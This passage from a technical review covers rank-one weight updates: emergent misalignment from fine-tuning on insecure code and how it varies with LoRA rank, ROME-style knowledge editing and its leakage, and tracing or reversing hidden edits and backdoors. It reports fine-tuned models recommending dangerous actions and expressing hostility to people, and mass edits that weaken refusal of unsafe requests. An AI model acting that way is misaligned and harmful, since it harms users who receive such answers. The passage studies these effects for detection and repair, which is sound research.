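For some behaviours, far fewer adapters are enough. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The models sometimes recommended dangerous actions or expressed hostility to people when asked ordinary questions unrelated to code.

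Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, interpreted a misaligned model with only nine rank-one adapters. Some of the adapters produced bad behaviour only in the context of the training data, while the others produced it generally. This division is much more informative than a list of words that activate each adapter, because it separates the narrow behaviour the model was trained on from its broad side effect.

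Their work also shows that a write direction can't always be read literally. They extracted a misalignment direction from a model's activations, and its cosine similarity with a rank-one adapter's write direction was only 0.04. An adapter can evidently cause misalignment without writing along the direction that represents it. Later layers may transform what the adapter adds, so interpreting a write direction requires tracing its effects through the rest of the network.

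### Does the write direction turn when the behaviour appears?

A rank-one adapter also lets researchers follow a single direction throughout training. An earlier paper by Turner and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, linked a sudden rotation of the write direction to the onset of misalignment. If that link were reliable, a developer could detect misalignment from the weights alone.

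The measure of rotation at step t is the cosine similarity between v_{t+5} − v_t and v_{t−5} − v_t, where v_t is the write vector at step t. It is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, because the two differences point in opposite directions. It is 0 when the vector's path turns at a right angle and +1 when the path reverses completely.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while training it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the first phase, the measure spiked suddenly near step 200, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. The later phases had no such spike. The measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting worse or improving, and it fluctuated more in later phases.

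This comparison has a gap because the spike comes from the run with a rank-one adapter, while Rao and colleagues label the misalignment scores as coming from a run with rank-32 adapters on all matrices. The later phases are better evidence because they show that the vector can turn many times without a matching change in behaviour.

A more direct objection is that the same rotation also occurs in training on harmless data, a finding by Isayama and colleagues (2026) that Masiak and colleagues cite. The rotation can therefore appear without the learned concept it was supposed to indicate, as did the concentrated updates that Altaf got from scrambled text.

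LoRA's algebra gives a reason to expect some rotation on any data. If G is the gradient ∂L/∂W, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂b = Ga and ∂L/∂a = Gᵀb. Since b starts at zero, a doesn't move at first, and b grows along −Ga, which depends on the random starting value of a. Once b is nonzero, a turns towards −Gᵀb, which changes −Ga and so rotates b. If G stayed constant, both vectors would keep turning until they lined up with the strongest singular component of −G. A turn early in training is therefore weak evidence of a particular behaviour, though this doesn't explain why the rotation is sometimes sudden.

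### How rank affects what the model learns

The most serious concern about rank-one adapters is that the rank constraint may change the behaviour under study. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that writing insecure code in the right places is a specific skill that takes many directions to learn. With too few directions, the easiest way to fit the training data may be to strengthen something the model already has, such as a general tendency to act like a malicious character. This tendency makes insecure code more likely, but it also affects the model's other behaviour.

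Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found the clearest support for this idea. They trained LoRAs of four ranks on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same 6,000 examples of insecure code for each, and sampled 800 answers per model across eight questions unrelated to code. Another language model judged which answers were both coherent and misaligned.

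| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Broad misalignment fell steadily as the rank increased, and full fine-tuning on the same data produced a rate of only 0.3 per cent. The effect of rank on insecure code is much less certain, because the rate was highest at rank 64 but the same at rank 32 as at rank 1.

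The first column falls partly because models with higher ranks answered more of the ordinary questions with code, which can't express much hostility. The share of answers in prose dropped from about 80 to 12 per cent. The second column corrects for this and still shows a large decline, although its last value is based on only about a hundred answers.

Drake and Eberstadt also computed a direction for a "misalignment persona" by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Rank-one training shifted the model's activations towards this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.17. The similarity fell to 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64, and it was −0.10 for full fine-tuning. On this dataset, LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore moved the model in opposite directions along the axis that a researcher would most want to read,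 so full fine-tuning isn't simply a LoRA with a very high rank.

### Where the pattern breaks down

The decline with rank doesn't hold for smaller models. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. They conclude that the effect appears abruptly somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

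That threshold can't apply to emergent misalignment in general. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found it in nine models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it increased only weakly with size. In one model with a billion parameters, up to 9 per cent of answers were misaligned. However, their datasets were different and included openly harmful medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt used that medical advice, even full fine-tuning made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 24 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require a low rank, which seems to matter mainly when the harm in the training data is hidden, as it is in insecure code.

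Other studies found different relationships between rank and misalignment.

| Study | Models | Ranks | Broad misalignment as rank increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 to 64 | falls from 10.4% to 1.3% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | 1 to 64 | stays at or below about 2% |
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2 to 512 | rises until about rank 50, then falls |
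| Nghiem and colleagues | four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 4, 16 and 128 | rises from 7% to 23% and 29% |

Cundy tested 18 ranks with three random seeds each, but the misalignment rate was only around 2 per cent, and most of the misalignment came from two of the questions. To save memory, Cundy stored the original model at lower precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank.

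The last row comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), in which Nghiem, Ho and colleagues used insecure code, bad medical advice and a sycophancy dataset. They did only one training run for each combination of model, dataset and rank, but misalignment rose between ranks 4 and 16 in all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Rank may have two opposing effects, which would reconcile these results. A very small adapter can't learn much, so raising the rank at first strengthens whatever the model learns from the data. Beyond some point, extra directions allow the model to learn the narrow task without changing its general behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, so their rank-4 adapters had far less capacity than adapters of the same rank on every matrix. This could explain why they saw only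 the initial strengthening. But this explanation allows the effect to peak at a different rank for each model, dataset and choice of matrices, so it can fit almost any result. Nobody has yet predicted where the peak will be.

Nghiem and colleagues also provide the best evidence that rank doesn't change what a model learns. They measured how fine-tuning shifted activations along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16, and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. On two harmful datasets, the shifts from full fine-tuning and LoRA had similarities of at least 0.91.

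These high similarities are limited evidence that the models learned the same thing, because seven numbers can distinguish only a few kinds of change. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics shifted the activations in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though not as far.

The 448 directions accurately describe the rank-one version of Ward and colleagues' reasoning model. Here too, the fully fine-tuned version has similar test scores but may have improved by other means. A direct check would be to remove these directions from the fully fine-tuned version's activations and see whether its reasoning gets worse.

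## Writing one concept into a layer with a rank-one edit

Researchers can calculate a rank-one update for a chosen concept, instead of training one and then working out what its directions mean. If they know which input to a layer stands for the concept and which output the layer should give for it, a short formula gives the weight update that produces that output and changes the layer's outputs for other inputs as little as possible on average. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, used the formula to edit image generators. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then used it to change single facts in language models, with a method they named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

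### Deriving the edit

Let i* be the target input and o* the target output. The edited matrix Ŵ = W + ΔW must satisfy Ŵi* = o*, so ΔW i* must equal o* − Wi*. Many updates meet this condition. The aim is to find the one that changes the layer's outputs least on a sample of past inputs x₁, …, x_n, measured by the total squared change, ‖ΔW x₁‖² + … + ‖ΔW x_n‖².

Each row of ΔW affects a different entry of the output, so the rows are separate problems. For a row d, the total squared change is the sum of (d·x_k)² over the sample. This equals dᵀCd, where C is the second-moment matrix, the sum of all the outer products x_k x_kᵀ. The row must also satisfy d·i* = ρ, where ρ is the matching entry of o* − Wi*. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the gradients of dᵀCd and d·i* must be parallel at the minimum. This gives Cd = λi* for some number λ, and so d = λC⁻¹i*. The condition d·i* = ρ then fixes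 λ at ρ / (i*ᵀC⁻¹i*). Stacking the rows gives

ΔW = (o* − Wi*)(C⁻¹i*)ᵀ / (i*ᵀC⁻¹i*).

The update is rank-one, although the problem didn't require it, because every row is a multiple of the same vector, the read direction C⁻¹i*. The write direction is o* − Wi*. Bau and colleagues point out that the read direction depends only on the target input and the statistics of past inputs, so it is the same for any new output.

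Both teams derived the formula slightly differently. They treat the layer as a memory that maps stored inputs to stored outputs with the smallest possible squared error, then look for the matrix that maps one new input exactly to its target output while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. They call the target input a key and the target output a value, but these are unrelated to the keys and values in attention layers. The derivation above gives the same result without assuming that training made W optimal for the old pairs.

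### Leakage in a small example

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, i* = (1, 0), o* = (0, 1), and C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then the read direction C⁻¹i* is (4/3, −2/3), and i*ᵀC⁻¹i* = 4/3. Dividing the read direction by 4/3 gives (1, −0.5). The missing output is o* − Wi* = (−1, 1), so ΔW has rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

For any other input x, the edit changes the layer's output by s(x) = (x·C⁻¹i*) / (i*·C⁻¹i*) times the change it makes for i*. The table compares this edit with one that uses i* instead of C⁻¹i* as the read direction.

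| Input | Share of the edit | Change in output | Share if C is ignored | Change if C is ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the target | 1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The formula leaves the layer's output for (0.5, 1) unchanged, even though this input overlaps with i*, but it changes the output for (0, 1), which is perpendicular to i*. The positive off-diagonal entries of C mean that the two entries of past inputs tended to have the same sign. Inputs like (0.5, 1) were therefore more typical, so the formula prioritizes keeping their outputs unchanged. If C is an average over past inputs, the mean squared change in output over those inputs is 1.5 with the formula and 2 without C.

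An edit is therefore clean only if all the other inputs that matter have little overlap with C⁻¹i*; it isn't enough for them to be perpendicular to i*. Any change in the outputs for these other inputs is leakage, and the average squared leakage over the sample can't fall below ‖o* − Wi*‖² / (i*ᵀC⁻¹i*). This bound is small when the output needs to change only slightly or when i* lies along directions in which the sampled inputs have small components. The formula minimises only the average, so the output for a rare input, or for one absent from the sample, can still change a lot.

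### Obtaining the target input and output

Bau and colleagues let users set the target input and output by selecting regions of images generated by StyleGAN2, a network that works without a text prompt. A user might copy a rider's helmet from one image and paste it onto a horse's head in another. The layer's output at the helmet becomes the target output, and its input at the horse's head becomes the target input. Selecting several more horses' heads improves the read direction. After about eight seconds of computation, the network also draws hats on horses in newly generated images. Because each block also contains nonlinear steps, Bau and colleagues take only the read direction from the formula and find the write direction by optimisation.

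ROME edits the MLP down-projection in one middle layer. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, for example, it takes three steps:

1. Generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, add the name "Space Needle" to each, and record the input to the down-projection at the last token of the name. The average of these inputs is i*.
2. Replace the layer's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector until the model completes "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a landmark. The result is o*. The weights stay fixed during this step.
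3. Estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text and apply the formula.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer, but Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results poorly predict where an edit will succeed.

The target input represents the Space Needle, not its location, so the edited layer gives roughly the same new output whenever the name appears, whatever the question. Limiting the change to the location depends entirely on the choice of o*. A second edit to the same subject would have nearly the same target input, so it would largely overwrite the first.

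### How well single edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbour score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the old answer is still more probable. The results are for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

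| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures, and it did slightly better on the larger GPT-J. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in various contexts and still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. It also made up details to fit the new fact, such as that Curie had invented the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME more consistent with the inserted facts than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

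These were good results for a single rank-one update, but the measures are lenient. Each compares only two answers, so random guessing scores 50 per cent on all three. The neighbour score covers similar subjects but not other facts about the edited subject, where the method of choosing i* makes leakage most likely.

Many later studies also use teacher forcing to score answers of several tokens. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question, and the model predicts each token of the answer in one pass. If the answer is "New York City", the model predicts "City" with "New York" already in its input. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success rates fell for every editing method when models wrote their own answers instead, and fell most for the weakest methods.

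### Perfusion

*Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to teach an image generator a new subject. Its method, Perfusion, edits the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers. The target input is the encoding of the word for the new subject, such as the name of a particular teddy bear.

Plain ROME failed at this for two reasons. First, it optimises the output at one position in the prompt, but the finished weight update acts at every position. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the encodings of the other words also contain some of i*, and the update changes their outputs in ways the optimisation didn't account for. This corrupted the images. Second, adding the updates for several subjects produced visual artefacts even when the prompt mentioned only one subject, probably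 because the target inputs overlapped.

To remove the mismatch, Tewel and colleagues apply the edit at every position during training as well. The formula for the edited layer can be rearranged as

Ŵx = W(x − s i*) + s o*,

where s is the share s(x) from above. The layer removes the part of the input that resembles i*, processes the rest as before, and adds the same share of o*. Training adjusts o* and the vector of the new word together, and keeps i* up to date as a running average of that word's encoding.

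To reduce interference, Perfusion replaces the second s with a gate, σ((s − β)/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the training values β = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, an input with s = 1 gets 92 per cent of o*, one with s = 0.5 gets 8 per cent, and one with s = 0.25 gets less than 1 per cent. After training, users can lower β to make the image look more like the subject or raise it to make the image follow the prompt more closely.

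The gate doesn't remove all leakage, because the first term still subtracts the full share. An input with s = 0.5 loses half of the layer's original response to i* and gains very little of o*. The gate also makes the update nonlinear, so it is no longer a fixed ΔW to add to the weights or inspect with an SVD.

Perfusion's other main feature is key-locking. The attention keys control where in the image each word has an effect, and the values control what appears there. When a method learns a subject from a few photographs, the new word often attracts attention across the whole image, which weakens the influence of the rest of the prompt. Tewel and colleagues therefore fix the target output of each key matrix to the key of the broader category, such as "teddy", and learn only the target outputs of the value matrices. The model then places the new bear in a scene as it would any teddy, but gives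 it its own appearance.

Storing a trained subject takes about 100 kilobytes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and one target output for each key and value matrix comes to about 25,000 numbers, or 100 kilobytes at four bytes each. Custom Diffusion (Kumari et al.) takes nearly 100 megabytes per subject, and full DreamBooth takes several gigabytes.

The researchers compared the methods on 11 subjects and 86 prompts. Measured by CLIP similarity, Perfusion balanced resembling the subject and following the prompt better than DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion or Textual Inversion, which learns only a new word vector. When people ranked the images, Perfusion averaged 2.18 on a scale where 3 is best, compared with 2.06 for Custom Diffusion and 1.75 for DreamBooth. Its lead over Custom Diffusion is reliable but small, and its main advantage is its smaller size. In a separate study, people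 rated Perfusion's images as realistic as the unedited model's.

Training the keys instead of locking them made the model follow prompts less well, which supports the idea behind key-locking. But locking can also be too restrictive. In one failure, a toy cat looked more and more like a generic toy as training continued.

### Damage from many edits

Perfusion adds a few subjects to a model, but correcting a language model's knowledge may take thousands of edits. Each edit also slightly changes the layer's output for unrelated inputs. If each of these changes is 1 per cent the size of a full edit and they point in unrelated directions, 10,000 of them add up to about one full edit, because such sums grow with the square root of their number. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100 full edits. Later edits can also undo earlier ones, because the matrix C, computed from Wikipedia text,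 gives no extra weight to the inputs that earlier edits targeted.

Some of the damage researchers first saw came from faulty code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced sudden model collapses to the original implementation, which occasionally produced an enormous update for a single edit. With the corrected code, GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits.

Even with correct code, repeated edits gradually degrade the model. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that the edits overfit the new facts and that the norm of the edited matrix grows disproportionately, so its layer contributes too much to the model's output. Their method, ENCORE, stops the optimisation of o* early and limits this growth. They report making 10,000 edits without any loss of performance on other tasks.

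MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced as a successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It treats the new facts as a goal to balance against the old ones instead of an exact condition. For a single fact in one layer, the update becomes

ΔW = (o* − Wi*)(C⁻¹i*)ᵀ / (λ + i*ᵀC⁻¹i*),

where λ sets how strongly to protect the old inputs. The read direction is the same as ROME's, and the edit is just weaker. In the example above, λ = 1 would move the output 57 per cent of the way to its target.

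### Restricting edits to unused directions

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to eliminate leakage. They collected the layer's inputs for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for the null space, the directions that none of these inputs use. A matrix P projects the update onto those directions. If the null space is exact, the update doesn't change the layer's output for any of the 100,000 inputs. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to earlier edits. The table shows scores on the same three measures as before, after 2,000 edits from CounterFact.

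| Method | Llama 3 8B: efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours | GPT-J: efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

ROME's scores are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the models had probably lost most of their knowledge. AlphaEdit did much better, but its neighbour score on Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points, even though the projection was supposed to leave existing knowledge unchanged.

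Liu, Liu and Li (2026) explain why in *BetaEdit*. With so many recorded inputs, every direction gets some use, so the exact null space usually contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in the second-moment matrix is below 0.01. Because the recorded inputs still use those directions a little, each edit slightly changes the layer's outputs for them. Liu and colleagues found that this leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and often exceeded MEMIT's.

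This is less surprising given how the rank-one formula is derived. Multiplying i* by C⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector of C by the corresponding eigenvalue, which already favours rarely used directions. This weighting gives the lowest possible average disturbance for a full-strength edit. AlphaEdit discards the heavily used directions and weights the rest equally, so unless the null space is exact, a full-strength edit can't disturb the sampled inputs less than ROME's formula does. In the two-dimensional example, C has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. Treating the smaller one as zero would give a mean squared change of 2, compared with the minimum of 1.5.

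Liu and colleagues' proposed repair, BetaEdit, restores the penalty for changing old outputs. It also adds the target inputs of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits. They tested it on CounterFact with one edit at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all possible answers, so a broken model scores about zero rather than 50 per cent.

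| Method | Llama 3 8B: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Qwen3-4B: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | GPT-J: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 0% | 85.3% | 0% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

In this comparison, MEMIT also protected earlier edits, and on Llama 3 and Qwen3 it kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit did. Much of AlphaEdit's original advantage may therefore have come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the null space. The result also depends on which facts are edited. On zsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers, MEMIT still reached 93.2 per cent on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits.

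BetaEdit postpones the collapse. Llama 3 still scored 57.4 on MMLU after 10,000 edits, compared with 10 for models that had collapsed. But BetaEdit doesn't stop edits from affecting similar subjects. The share of neighbouring facts answered correctly fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent on Llama 3 and from 14.0 to 3.8 per cent on Qwen3.

The method also relies on each edit having a different subject. Liu and colleagues tried taking the target input from the last token of the prompt instead of the subject's name. Even with protection for earlier edits, efficacy on Llama 3 was only 54.7 per cent after 300 edits, and the model had broken down by 2,000. The last token is often a common word such as "is", so different edits have similar target inputs and interfere with each other. Several edits to one subject would cause the same problem.

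### An independent check of AlphaEdit

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with the published code and confirmed AlphaEdit's three main scores after 2,000 edits. The method also worked well on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8 per cent and a neighbour score of 80.0 per cent. However, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. The researchers couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this, but high scores for single answers don't guarantee a usable model.

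They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. After 5,000, all three scores were between 46 and 52 per cent on every model, about what guessing would give. After 10,000, efficacy was back at 97.8 per cent on GPT-J and had partly recovered, to 69.4 per cent, on Llama 3 8B. Another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair a broken model, and Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit still worked on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, so the GPT-J result at 5,000 may be an error. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

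The damage to other abilities is easier to interpret because it increased over many measurements. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at refusing unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones. Making thousands of factual corrections could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

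AlphaEdit failed on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about the method, because the model scored close to 50 per cent on all three measures even before editing, which suggests a problem with the test. The Gemma-2 result is more informative. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling distorts the edit's intended change.

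*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes one of the newer variants, EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate. The paper itself deals with merging several people's edits into one model.

### Facts that follow from an edit

An edited model often gives the new fact but fails to draw conclusions from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not infer that the tower is in France or that a visitor would need euros to buy a ticket. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and found 61.5 per cent accuracy on direct questions about the edited facts, but only 12.5 per cent on questions that combine an edited fact with others.

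This is partly because of how ROME obtains its target input and output. It optimises o* so that the model produces "Paris" after one kind of prompt, and the loss doesn't cover the other consequences of being in Paris. ROME computes the target input, i*, from the subject's name at one layer. If a question describes the Space Needle without naming it, the model may identify the building at a different token or in a later layer, so the edited matrix may never receive an input that resembles i*. A read direction that responds to little besides i* limits leakage, but it also makes the edit less likely to take effect when a prompt refers to the subject indirectly.

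He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited different layers and identified three kinds of failure:

- The model may complete the first step of its reasoning too late, when the remaining layers no longer have the information they need for the second.
- Edits in later layers carry over poorly to other wordings.
- The model may overfit and give the edited answer even where the question asks for something else, such as "Paris" when asked for a country.

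Their remedy for the first two is Redundant Editing, which writes a fact more than once. It raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. These figures imply a rise from about 16 to 32 per cent, so most two-step answers were still wrong. The extra edits also caused more leakage and made the text less natural, as one would expect from more updates.

Other repairs change more than one stored fact. MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, also edits the parts of the network that pass a fact on to later steps of reasoning. It reduced the gap between direct and combined questions from 49 to about 25 points and improved accuracy on both. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists related facts that should change and others that should stay the same, optimises the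 target outputs together, and skips edits that look too risky. This spread the intended changes more effectively and protected other facts better. But somebody has to supply the lists, and no finite list can cover everything that follows from a new fact.

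## Removing or reversing a concept in the weights

Anyone who has both a fine-tuned model and its original can remove everything that fine-tuning added by restoring the original weights. Removal is harder when the original weights are missing, or when the update also contains something worth keeping, such as a useful skill learned together with a bias. Researchers have tried four operations for these cases:

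- Deleting the strongest singular components of the edited matrix. This requires only the edited model, but the unwanted change has to be strong enough to stand out from the original weights.
- Shrinking selected entries within those components. This also requires a list of the facts to undo.
- Deleting the weakest components of the update ΔW. This requires the original weights, and it helps only if the unwanted behaviour depends on weak components more than the useful skill does.
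- Subtracting the difference between two updates. This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour and of its opposite.

All four change the weights permanently, unlike projecting a direction out of the activations while the model runs.

### Tracing an edit

Single-fact edits such as ROME's make a good test because researchers know exactly what changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who has an edited model but doesn't have the original matrix or know which fact changed. The auditor must name the new answer and restore the old one.

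The tracing method EditScope uses the rest of the network to decode the edited matrix. The experiment used 600 versions of the MLP down-projection, each with a different ROME edit, and inserted them into the model one at a time. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the matrix varied. EditScope then trained the other weights in the edited layer until the model produced the new answer for each matrix.

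On edits held out from training, the decoder named the new answer in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For kinds of fact absent from training, it did so in 87 to nearly 100 per cent. Youssef and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting, because ROME makes the new answer far more probable than it needs to be. Results for other editing methods fit this explanation. Accuracy was above 99 per cent for MEND, and 91 and 66 per cent for MEMIT on two models. For AlphaEdit, which overfits less, it was 2 to 3 per cent.

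The experiment gives the auditor more help than the task suggests, because making the training set requires the original model. Each training matrix is the original matrix plus one edit, and an auditor who has the original could find the suspect model's edit by subtraction. The auditor might instead make the training edits on top of the suspect model, but each matrix would then contain two edits.

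An auditor with both the original and edited weights can subtract them to get the update, then look for the edited subject more directly. The read direction of a ROME update is C⁻¹i*, so multiplying it by an estimate of C gives i*, the layer's input for the subject's name, up to a constant. The auditor can then compare this vector with the inputs that candidate names produce. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) presents a two-stage attack on such updates, along with a defence called subspace camouflage. If a company edits a model to remove private information, anyone with both versions might be able to use such an attack to find out what the company removed.

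### Why a strong edit shows without the original

ROME changes a weight matrix W into W′ = W + σuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. If s is the largest singular value of W, standard inequalities show that the largest singular value of W′ is at least σ − s and the second largest is at most s. So when σ is more than twice s, W′ has exactly one singular value larger than s. The corresponding singular vectors get closer to u and v as σ grows.

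Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit adds 10 to the bottom-right entry. The edited matrix has singular values of 11 and 2. Deleting the stronger component removes the edit, along with the original 1 in that entry. If the edit adds only 0.5, the singular values are 2 and 1.5. Deleting the stronger component now removes the original 2 but leaves the edit in place.

Real models range between these two cases. Youssef and colleagues compared the direction of ROME's update with the directions of the edited matrix's components. In GPT2-XL, the update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the strongest component, so their directions were almost identical. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 with the strongest component and 0.45 with the next. In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.20 with the strongest and between 0.25 and 0.37 with each of the next three, so the edit was spread over several components.

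WeightWatch was much less reliable without the original weights, missing most triggers in three of five backdoored models. A ROME edit is an easier target because the entire change lies in one direction of one matrix.

### Undoing a single edit

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues deleted the k strongest components of the edited matrix. They tested this on 310 single ROME edits. The table shows how often the first token of the model's answer matched the original model's, and how often the model still gave the edited answer.

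| Model | Original answer, k = 1 | Original answer, best k | Edited answer, same k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% |

The results for k = 1 follow from the similarities. One deletion is enough for most edits to GPT2-XL but almost useless in Llama 3. With enough deletions, the edited answer disappears more reliably than the original answer returns.

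Matching the original answer is also a lenient test, because many answers begin with a word such as "the". For the prompt "Malha, in", GPT-J originally continued with "the state of São" and after the reversal with "the north of the country", which begins with the same word. GPT2-XL placed a highway in Georgia before the edit and in Mexico after the reversal. In these examples, both models stopped giving the planted answer, but neither clearly recovered the original one.

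The whole distribution over next tokens also moved back towards the original. Youssef and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Deleting 15 components reduced the divergence from 6.0 to 0.01 in GPT2-XL and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. These figures come from prompts about the edited facts, so they don't measure the effect on the models' other knowledge.

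Two other checks suggest that the side effects are small. Llama 3 did about as well on six language-understanding tests after the reversal as before it. The researchers also had models continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens after deleting k components from one matrix, for each k from 0 to 15. An unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, so the deletions rarely changed its text. With an edited matrix the average was 2.46, so a higher average could be a sign of tampering. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 unedited and 1.84 edited.

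Other editing methods need very different numbers of deletions. For MEND, deleting one component from each edited matrix restored 74 per cent of the original answers in GPT2-XL and 71 per cent in GPT-J. Deleting a second component reduced GPT-J's figure to 11 per cent. An auditor without the original model can't measure these percentages, so they can't tell how many components to delete.

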